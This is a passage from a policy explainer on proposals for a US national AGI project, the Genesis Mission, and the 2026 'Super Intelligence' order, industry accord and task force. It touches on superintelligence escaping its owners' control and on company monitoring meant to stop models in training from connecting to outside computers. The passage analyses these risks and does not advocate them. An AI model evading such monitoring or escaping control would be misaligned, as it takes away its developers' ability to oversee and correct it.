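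The comparison is inexact because the companies' total includes warehouses, offices and data centres abroad, and much of their computing power serves customers. Still, the government's main contribution would be the power to combine what rival companies own, rather than money. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's computing resources under one organisation would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five and bring forward its growth by about a year. The DX rating could therefore matter more than the budget, since it would let the project take chips that the companies had already ordered.

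### Could it stay hidden?

A project of this size could not stay hidden. The US National Intelligence Program, the main budget for American intelligence agencies, was $76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024. A secret project funded at the Apollo level would cost more than three times that each year. It would also take most of the AI chips in the country. The companies expecting those chips would soon notice, and so would the engineers who connect power plants to the grid.

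Hiding the purpose would be easier. The government could rent computing power from commercial data centres under classified contracts, so satellite photographs of the buildings would not show who was using them. Spread over twenty sites, 7.4 gigawatts comes to 370 megawatts per site, which would not look unusual next to the largest commercial data centres. Most of the tens of thousands of people at the Manhattan Project's Oak Ridge plants similarly did not know what they were making. But a new project would need thousands of contractors and researchers to keep quiet, and Soviet spies got into the original project despite its security.

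### The case for racing and "The Manhattan Trap"

A month after the Commission published its recommendation, Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford set out the case for such a race in order to attack it. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), they reconstruct that case roughly as follows.

1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage over every other state.
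2. States put their own survival first, and they understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A rival such as China will therefore try to build it.
4. If the rival succeeds first, the United States will be at its mercy.
5. The United States must therefore get there first.

The first premise is very strong. It requires the advantage to come suddenly, because other states could keep up with gradual progress or interfere in time. It also requires the advantage to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy American cities is not at the mercy of the United States. Katzke and Futerman accept the first two premises for the sake of argument, without claiming that superintelligence would provide such an advantage. They argue that racing would then be a terrible idea, for three reasons.

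The first danger is war. If China understands that an American project would leave it defenceless, it has a reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the work is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to limit the risk of nuclear retaliation. The United States could avoid such an attack in three ways, none of them promising. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but in that case it would not be racing to build it. The project might stay secret, but its scale makes that unlikely. Or China might expect to win the race itself, but the race would then be too close for the United States to have a lead it could use to work on safety.

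Loss of control is the next danger. A system that can defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of its owner. The case for racing depends on a sudden jump in ability, which would leave little time to test methods of control. If that jump came from recursive self-improvement, as in the intelligence explosion Good described, it would increase the winner's advantage but also make the system harder to control. Competition adds to the danger by drawing people and money away from safety research.

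Finally, a project might avoid both dangers and still destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. Whoever controlled a system able to dominate other countries could also use it at home. Katzke and Futerman think a successful coup would become far more likely, and that a fast, secret project would give the public no say in preventing one.

They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. With their illustrative numbers, one state's payoffs look like this.

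| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

A state that is sure its rival will hold back does best to hold back too, for a payoff of 10 instead of 2. If it is sure the rival will race, it does best to race, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. (Read in the usual order, the paper's own table has the 2 and the 0 swapped. Holding back would then be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.)

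Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one ninth. A state could therefore keep to a treaty even if it thought the other side would probably cheat. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

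Katzke and Futerman disagree with the advocates of racing mainly over the value of 2 given to racing alone. If that value were 9, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would not race before holding back itself. If it were above 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival does. Someone who expects the United States to control its system, avoid war and remain a democracy will set the value well above 10. Katzke and Futerman's three dangers are reasons to set it low.

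Their argument about war is the least certain of the three. The United States did not bomb the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, even while it alone had atomic weapons, but Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Their hopes for inspection have also become harder to defend. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres, but companies now build data centres on that scale for ordinary commercial work. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the computers were doing as well as where they were.

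The argument about control is stronger, at least against people who accept the first premise. It has much less force against people who think AGI will spread gradually through the economy, but they also have little reason to want a race, since in that case a country could fall somewhat behind without losing everything.

### How competition reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, offers a simple mathematical model of why competitors might neglect safety. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

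A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it, and 1 minus its "enmity" if the other team wins safely. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a safe win by the other team no better than a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2, both teams know this, and the enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.9, its score is 0.6. B can beat that with a safety level just below 0.6, for a payoff of almost 0.6. If A wins, B gets only half of 0.9, or 0.45, so B cuts its precautions and takes the lead.

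A therefore has to be less careful. If A lowers its level of care to 0.6, its score rises to 0.9, and B can win only by going below 0.3. B would then get slightly less than 0.3, whereas it gets exactly 0.3 if it lets A win, so it no longer gains by overtaking. A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

In general, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The resulting chance of disaster is as follows.

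| A's lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |

A national project would probably widen the United States' lead by pooling American companies' resources, which would let developers be more cautious with less risk of losing the race. An openly declared race would probably also increase enmity. If the lead grew from 0.1 to 0.3 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would fall only from 80% to 70%, because the added enmity would cancel most of the benefit of the larger lead.

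Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can tell how much safety it must give up to win. This complicates the case for inspection, although inspectors who only check whether a state has stopped a project need not reveal how good its researchers are.

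The percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out most of what states can do. Its teams cannot negotiate, spy on each other, attack each other's laboratories or buy more chips. They choose a safety level once and never learn anything that might change it. In the model, better safety research always slows development, whereas in practice it can also make a system more useful. A safe AI counts as a complete success for the winning side, even if a few officials use it to seize power.

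### Apollo as the alternative

Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, want a large national programme but reject the wartime model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the legal site Lawfare, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that the Manhattan Project was secret and aimed at a single use, whereas Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology that both companies and the armed forces used. They think, as Ball does, that AGI will resemble electricity more than a bomb, and they expect the country that applies it most widely to gain the most.

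Public trust is central to their case. They point out that nuclear power caused very few deaths in the United States but lost support partly because people associated it with weapons. A secret military AGI project could reduce support for AI in the same way. It would also provoke a contest in building power plants and data centres, where China is very strong. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

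Their programme would pay for AI education, help small businesses to adopt the technology, and fund uses such as health care and cyber defence. It would support research into alternatives to today's dominant model designs, in case China found a better one first. Safety research, shared data, new energy supplies and diplomacy with China complete the list. They give no budget for it, but they note that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took about 0.4% of GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. (Berg and Ho's figure for Apollo is twice as high because they use NASA's peak year.)

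This would probably alarm China less than a declared race for military dominance, and it would suit a technology with thousands of uses. But Apollo was also a race. President Kennedy chose the Moon largely because the United States had a chance of beating the Soviet Union there, and everyone could see who was ahead. A public AGI programme would likewise let rivals follow its progress closely, and in the race model that kind of knowledge made teams less careful. Chessen and Martell's plan also works best if AGI arrives gradually. If AGI arrived suddenly, as the case for racing assumes, adult education and help for small businesses would have little effect on who controlled it.

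## The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, a year after the Commission asked for a race to AGI, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up research with AI. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its subject was science in general. The Department of Energy (DOE), which owns 17 national laboratories and maintains the country's nuclear weapons, runs the programme. At the launch, the department aimed to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade" (McKenzie, 2025).

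### The order and its deadlines

Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), on 24 November. It calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House press release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), names the Apollo programme as the inspiration instead. The order does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, complained that coverage was "overly centric on the AI", when the point was AI for science and engineering (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*).

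The Manhattan comparison is also weak because the wartime project had one goal, whereas Genesis started with 26 "challenges", from fusion power to digitising old nuclear records. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that most of the challenges drew on research already under way at the laboratories, and urges DOE to choose fewer.

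The energy secretary, Chris Wright, has to build and operate the mission's computing platform, and Gil handles the daily work. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, leads the mission overall and coordinates the other agencies. The order gave Wright a series of deadlines, and he reports on progress to the president once a year.

| Days after signing | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national challenges |
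| 90 | 22 February | Identify the available computers, storage and networks |
| 120 | 24 March | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 | 22 July | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments |
| 270 | 21 August | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on one challenge |

DOE published its 26 challenges in February, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*. The department showed the platform at a Washington summit on 22 July, a month before the last deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. The director of one national laboratory said at the summit that he looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges".

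### From data to experiments and back

The order describes the parts of the platform, and DOE's later documents show how they are supposed to fit together.

1. **Data.** The laboratories collect decades of measurements and simulation results and put them into a form that a model can learn from. This is slow work. A dataset may be available for download and still lack the labels and explanations that make it usable.
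2. **Computers.** DOE's supercomputers run simulations and train models. New machines for AI include Lux at Oak Ridge, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne.
3. **Scientific models.** Researchers train a large model for each field, such as fusion or combustion, to predict results that would take much longer to simulate or measure.
4. **Agents.** A language model receives a scientist's question, looks up relevant documents, writes a plan, runs simulations, reads the results and revises the plan, with a person overseeing it.
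5. **Automated laboratories.** Robots carry out the experiments that the agent proposes. The results go back into the data, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a laboratory needs an alloy that stays strong inside a hot reactor. Its model predicts the strength of 10,000 possible mixtures. The agent picks 20, some because their predicted strength is high and others because the predictions for them are uncertain. Robots cast the samples and test them overnight, and the laboratory adds the 20 results to the training data. The next round of predictions is a little more accurate, so the agent chooses better samples.

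Kratsios predicted that such methods would shorten discovery "from years to days or even hours", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. That seems plausible for a calculation, but much less so for testing whether a reactor material survives ten years of radiation. Some funded projects aim to close the whole loop, including one at Los Alamos for "closed-loop nuclear fuel qualification", according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Qualification means establishing that a new fuel is safe to use.

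The system relies largely on private companies' models for general reasoning. Scientists can choose a commercial model through the platform's "Model Access Gateway" and use it without buying it separately. DOE's page *Transformational AI and Data* offers scientific instructions written for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. DOE is therefore adding scientific tools to frontier models that it does not control.

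Even the mission's own language model depends on a company. In July 2026 DOE announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model meant to carry out long scientific computing tasks. Arcee AI (2026), the American start-up building it, says it will secure the compute, train the model and release it, while the laboratories will supply data, design the tests and check the results. The system Arcee builds around the model will require human approval for decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, but once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without that system.

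DOE's hardware is also small compared with a national AGI project. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, calls Lux and Equinox "modest", at about 10,000 AI chips each. Nvidia has announced 100,000 for Solstice. If each chip did the work of three H100s, the three machines together would equal about 360,000 H100s, just over 1% of the 27 million that Berg and Ho estimate for a national project.

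### How much of the money is new

The largest figure comes from the July summit, where Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments from over 15 agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities that agencies would contribute. It does not describe a single new fund. The sums in the table overlap, so adding them would count some money twice.

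| Amount | What it pays for or represents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| $265 million | AI work at DOE, including $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency | New money in a budget law of July 2025, before the order |
| $320 million | DOE awards of December 2025, mainly to national laboratories | Mostly DOE's regular budget |
| $293 million | DOE's call for proposals of March 2026 | Mostly DOE's regular budget |
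| Over $5 billion | Commitments by more than 15 agencies, July 2026 | Includes plans for a fiscal year that had not begun |
| $2.5 billion | Company pledges of computing power, model access and other help | Private |

GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* gives some of the agencies' shares. The Department of War planned more than $200 million for fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion for 2027. The National Science Foundation committed $380 million to 20 automated laboratory sites and up to about $180 million more to data. These amounts total roughly $2.1 billion, most of it for fiscal 2027, whose budget Congress had not yet settled.

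DOE's own awards are much smaller. In July it selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, with universities leading 168 of them and national laboratories 87. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to Prometheus, a project to use AI to help design, license, build and operate nuclear reactors. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reports that the Prometheus team had also raised more than $200 million from industry partners and $30 million in private capital. In October DOE made twelve more awards, worth $159 million in total.

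The clearest new public money is the $265 million from the 2025 budget law, which Congress passed four months before Genesis existed. IFP attributes most of the $320 million and the $293 million to DOE's regular annual budget, and Lockwood also writes that the mission began without additional funding. A department with a flat budget can pay for a new programme by relabelling work it already funds or by cutting other work. IFP found a good deal of relabelling, and critics accuse DOE of cutting other work. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds.

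The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new DOE office of AI and quantum computing, which would support Genesis, but both chambers refused. A Senate draft of November 2026 would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Gil told FedScoop that the mission was having less impact than it should because it was short of money.

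Companies have partly filled the gap. About 70 organisations had joined the Genesis Mission Consortium by November, up from 40 in July, and industry had pledged $2.5 billion to the mission. Much of that is computing power and "tokens", the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. A company that values its donated tokens at list price gives up less than the amount it pledges, because it charges more than the model costs to run. In return, consortium members benefit from DOE's data, expertise and facilities, according to IFP.

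Even if agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be about 4% of the $122 billion a year that Berg and Ho calculated for a modern Manhattan Project. A programme of this size can change how scientists work but could not fund a state competitor to OpenAI.

### "Self-improving" models

Section 50404 of the 2025 budget law, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404*, requires the energy secretary to "initiate seed efforts for self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering". This sounds much closer to a superintelligence programme than anything in the Genesis order. The section provides $150 million for these efforts and for preparing the data that the models need. A reader who knows Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" could easily think that Congress had funded one.

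In the law, "seed" appears to mean only start-up funding. The American Institute of Physics expected the money to go mainly towards cleaning and preparing data. The Department of Energy (DOE) gave the modelling work to ModCon, a consortium led by the computer scientist Rick Stevens at Argonne, and awarded it $30 million. One of ModCon's groups works on "self-improving models". *What is ModCon?* (2026), a set of slides from a public DOE briefing, explains what the group means by this. The group's software, APEIRON, does four things.

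1. It monitors a scientific model while researchers use it.
2. It detects "drift", which means that new data no longer resemble the training data or that the model's predictions are getting worse.
3. It starts further training on the new data.
4. It monitors the model's performance.

This is useful for an X-ray laser, for example, where a model predicts the intensity of each pulse from the machine's settings. After engineers replace a part, the same settings produce slightly different pulses, and the predictions become less accurate. APEIRON detects the growing error and retrains the model on recent pulses until it is accurate again.

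This is maintenance, and probably very useful. The model adapts to changes in the machine, but it does not design a better model or a better way to learn. DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines had a similar aim. In April 2026 the group was still working on using APEIRON at scale, and it had only part of ModCon's $30 million, which also had to fund work on data, agents, evaluation and safety.

The Department of Energy's vocabulary became more misleading in the autumn. After the White House renamed AI in September, the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) described the October projects as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". The projects include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and software for designing enzymes, and several still have "AI" in their titles.

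### Whether the loop could reach AI itself

The alloy laboratory shows why a closed experimental loop is not recursive self-improvement. After ten rounds, it has a stronger alloy and a model that predicts alloys more accurately. The agent that chose the experiments chooses better only because it has better predictions, and nothing in the process has made it better at building AI.

The argument is less simple when the research produces something AI needs. One Genesis challenge is to design more efficient chips, for "both AI computing and national security". Better chips could train better models, which could then help to design the next chips. This feedback loop is real, but people decide what to build with the chips, and manufacturing slows the loop down. Suppose a new chip takes a year to design and another year to make and test. An AI that designs ten times faster would cut the cycle from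 24 months to about 13, and even instant design would leave the 12 months of making and testing.

Genesis automates some AI development more directly. ModCon is building agents that turn raw scientific data into training data, and agents that look for weaknesses in finished models. Under OpenAI's broad definition, this is public funding for recursive self-improvement, though the stated aim is to help DOE's research teams produce scientific models faster. Anthropic's definition requires a system that designs its own successor without help, and ModCon's published plans include no such system.

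Genesis-Science-1 might contribute more, although nobody involved presents it as an AI researcher. Arcee plans to train it to modernise code, work with programs for AI chips, run long computing jobs and recover when a tool fails. An agent that does AI research needs the same skills, and OpenAI's agents still failed at most attempts to launch training runs. If a model learns to manage a month-long simulation through the laboratories' tests, a company could apply the same methods to training its next model. The state would then have unintentionally helped to automate AI research.

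The public part of Genesis passes only one of the four questions, the one about state funding and direction, and even there the state does not direct the commercial models inside the platform. The classified part is harder to judge. Jamison (2026) writes in *The Genesis Mission* that the National Nuclear Security Administration, DOE's weapons agency, will work on "classified AI development" and advanced models. The 2025 law gave the agency $115 million for AI, close to the $120 million a year that a secret laboratory of 200 researchers would spend on AI agents. The agency's published Genesis challenges concern weapon parts, materials and tracing nuclear debris, so there is no particular reason to suspect a hidden project on self-improvement, but the sum alone would not rule one out.

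## The American Super Intelligence order, accord and Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to call AI "Super Intelligence" and signed a voluntary safety accord with executives from six technology companies. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence. The order changes vocabulary, the accord sets out company safety checks, and the Force is a committee that advises the president. Despite their names, none of them begins the project that the USCC proposed in 2024.

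### The renaming order

Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies must also stop acknowledging the old terms "in any applicable setting". The order does not change the wording of statutes or require agencies to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants. Hindustan Times printed the full text.

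The most important part of the order is its definition of "Super Intelligence", which covers whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for "a given set of human-defined objectives". A spam filter bought by a federal agency therefore counts as "Super Intelligence", because it predicts which messages are junk and moves them to meet the objective people have given it. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a legal analysis, likewise concludes that the order changes the government's terminology but not the scope of the law.

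Oddly, the definition fits a spam filter better than it fits some versions of superintelligence. A self-improving system that had come to pursue goals nobody gave it might not count, because the statute refers to objectives that people define. (A lawyer could reply that its builders had at least given it objectives at the start.)

This definition may be temporary. The order gave Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. He also had to recommend whether it should expand or replace the existing one, and which other laws Congress would need to amend. No new definition appears to have become public by early December, but the order only required Kratsios to send his proposal to the president, so he may have met the deadline. Trump could then change the executive branch's definition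 himself, but changing the statute would require an act of Congress.

The choice of definition could affect funding. Mondaq expects any new definition to affect the laws that authorise AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. If Congress reserved the term for systems far beyond human ability, a budget for "SI research" would be evidence of a superintelligence programme. Under the current definition, that budget could pay for almost any software that learns from data. The order itself provides no money, and the only cost it assigns is that of its own publication, which Kratsios's office must pay.

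Trump explained the change to the UN General Assembly a week earlier by saying that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Hindustan Times describes the new name as an attempt to improve AI's poor public image.

### The White House accord

Trump signed the accord after a lunch with nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders. The other six signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company makes four commitments in the one-page document, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

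1. It will use internal controls to monitor its models during training and use, covering risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Independent outside auditors or evaluators will assess the controls and the monitoring.
4. An independent committee of the board will review the reports of the internal team and the auditors.

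Suppose a company forbids a model in training to connect to outside computers, and installs software to block and record any attempt. The internal team finds that the software misses one type of connection and has the software fixed. The auditor tests the fix. The board committee reads both reports and can press the executives if the problem persists. The four commitments do not require anyone to send those reports to a government official, or give an official the power to stop the training.

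The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". A company that falsely said it was complying could perhaps face a claim for misleading its customers or investors, but it could also withdraw. The text allows for the measures to become laws or regulations later.

On 3 December, officials met the signatories' representatives and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

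| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for introducing controls, including ones to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for its controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (the companies "will aim" to do this) |

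These dates make the accord easier to check. But an auditor hired at the end of December would have only a month before the board committee met, and might not have final standards to audit against until the day of the meeting. The first reviews will probably show that the teams and auditors exist, but very little about how safe the models are.

The controls are supposed to "monitor the alignment of models", which roughly means checking that the models behave as their developers intend. The government is asking companies to make sure their systems obey, and it lets the companies decide whose instructions the systems should follow.

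### Reviews before release

The government had already arranged to examine some models itself under an order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. PPC Land (2026) describes the order's main feature as a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before their release. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities, directed agencies to improve their cyber defences and expanded AI-related hiring.

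Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. His June order is only partly the "full circle" that PPC Land calls it, because it lets companies decline a review, whereas Biden's order placed requirements on developers.

Anthropic was then restricting its Mythos model to a group of trusted partners, including banks and large technology companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it but had criticisms. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said safety frameworks should continue to develop through democratic institutions.

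### The Force and its charter

Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, is the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. He has three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce.

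*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The announcement gave no timetable and did not specify the group's authority. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* summarises a charter obtained by POLITICO, which asks the Force to recommend how government and industry could better prepare for threats from AI. It covers areas including finance, energy, transport, farming and emergency services, with special attention to biological threats and the water supply. Former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks, who previously coordinated AI policy for Trump, will advise from outside.

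The Force has 120 days to produce a report on AI risks, civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' board committees are supposed to have met. Wiles can then extend the Force's work or transfer it to another agency.

The charter also calls for a review of how AI laboratories report security breaches, hacking and "jailbreaks" (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) to the government. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group will consider whether to require these reports by law. A reporting requirement could become its most useful recommendation, because officials cannot respond to an incident that a company does not disclose.

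Published accounts of the charter mention no budget for the Force and no power to give companies orders. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found on 5 October that nothing released by then gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. Members of the Force helped to set the accord's dates in December, but that does not give them the power to punish a company for missing one. Some members have considerable powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, can sue companies for deceiving consumers, but it could do that before the Force existed.

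### Prosecutors

The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force has more direct access to legal powers. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it in a memorandum dated 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the task force absorbed an AI task force set up in January and that its members come from the FBI and several of the department's divisions. It coordinates cases against foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters that misuse AI, recommends enforcement priorities and is the department's contact for Clayton's group.

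If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges or settle, except in an emergency. The National Law Review expects these notices to slow some investigations, although prosecutors do not seem to need the task force's approval. It also expects companies' lawyers to gain another place to argue their case.

The task force will also write guidance on how to judge companies' compliance measures. American prosecutors often consider such measures when deciding whether to charge a company. The hope of more lenient treatment might therefore give companies a reason to carry out the audits they promised under the accord, even though the law does not enforce that promise.

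### Does any of this build or fund a system?

As far as public documents show, none of these measures builds or funds a superintelligent system. The September order has superintelligence in its title but applies the word to technology that companies have already built. Neither the order nor the published accounts of the other measures mention AI that designs its own successor. The June order comes closest to building something, with a phrase about helping to "cultivate America's advanced AI-enabled capabilities", quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). In the order this is a goal for cooperation with companies on security, and it is much too vague to be a plan for a particular system.

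Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the future depended on countries that adopt the technology, "responsible companies that build it", and a public that does not give in to fear. On this view, the state buys and promotes the technology, while companies decide what to build.

The measures could still make a later government-run project easier. Reviews before release would show officials what the best models can do, and the Force brings together the heads of intelligence and Pentagon research. If Wiles moved the Force's work to a permanent agency, that agency would start with contacts in every major American AI company. But knowing what a model can do does not give officials control over its design. The contracts and priority orders that the USCC proposed would have given the state far more influence. Clayton also oversees intelligence agencies with secret budgets, so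 the Force's public record cannot show whether those agencies fund their own AI projects.

### Polls, an election and a proposed ban

The administration is promoting AI to a public that has become wary of it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, reported by Bloomberg and cited by Hindustan Times, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Those who want stricter guardrails may still disagree about which rules to adopt. Opposition to data centres is much weaker evidence of fear about superintelligence than support for guardrails is, since people may object to the noise, water use or price of electricity.

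The White House has responded to the complaint about electricity with another voluntary pledge, which is not legally binding. Seven technology companies promised in March to pay for the power their data centres need, and the administration extended the pledge to utilities, state officials and data-centre developers in July, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

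The new Democratic majorities elected to Congress in November 2026 take their seats on 3 January 2027, about a month before the Force's report is due. They will be able to hold hearings and demand documents. Passing a law will be harder, because Trump opposes federal regulation of AI and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, wants to go much further than audits and has proposed a bill to prohibit superintelligence. The renaming order makes such a ban harder to discuss, because a literal ban on what the executive branch calls "Super Intelligence" would also cover spam filters. A workable law needs its own definition that inspectors can apply before a system is finished. Testing a system's abilities would be too late if the danger begins when it first runs. A limit on training compute can be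 applied earlier, but it could miss a small, efficient system and prohibit a large, harmless one.

Lawmakers drafting any ban must also decide whether it covers the government. If they exempted classified laboratories, only the state could lawfully build superintelligence, and a law meant to prevent such a system could instead give the government control of it.

### The case for the Force and the case against it

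The administration argues that the United States must stay ahead of China and can manage the risks without new regulation. Trump told the UN that whoever wins "SI" wins overall, and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". Kupor argued in a CNBC interview on 12 October that there is "no magical kill switch", because rivals would keep developing AI if America slowed down. He also wants the government to check companies' safety claims. Under one arrangement he suggested, outside auditors would report to company boards, and officials could verify the results and take enforcement action. He thinks existing law on product liability and corporate responsibility already gives companies good reason to be careful.

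His point about rivals is a serious argument against an American pause. In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, a state that is certain its rival will race does best to race too. But the rival's choice is not fixed, and Washington has agreed to talks with Beijing about AI. The argument is also weak against compulsory audits, because the companies have already promised to do them, and a legal duty to do them on the same dates would not obviously slow anyone down.

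Trump's claim of a large lead further weakens the case for haste. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader can take more precautions as its lead grows. If the United States is that far ahead, it can use some of its lead to make development safer and still finish first.

Clayton has a different argument for the voluntary approach. He expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the financial industry. This argument has some merit, since AI companies know far more about their systems than officials do. But banks know the Federal Reserve can restrict their business if they refuse to cooperate, and Clayton's group has no comparable power.

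Democratic critics focus on that weakness. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Force lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or amount to public relations. Trahan's objection is harder to answer, because a president can dissolve a task force at any time and the companies can abandon a voluntary accord just as easily. The answer to Gottheimer's question depends on what the Force recommends. A legal duty to report serious incidents, with independent checks on the companies' audits, would be a real protection if Congress passed it, while recommending only more pledges would amount largely to public relations.

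## China's state plans for general AI

Chinese official plans have mentioned general AI since 2017, and the national plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for exploring ways to develop it. Several cities and provinces have policies to promote it, and a state-backed institute in Beijing exists to build it. How close this comes to a superintelligence programme depends partly on the translation of one word.

### A term with two meanings

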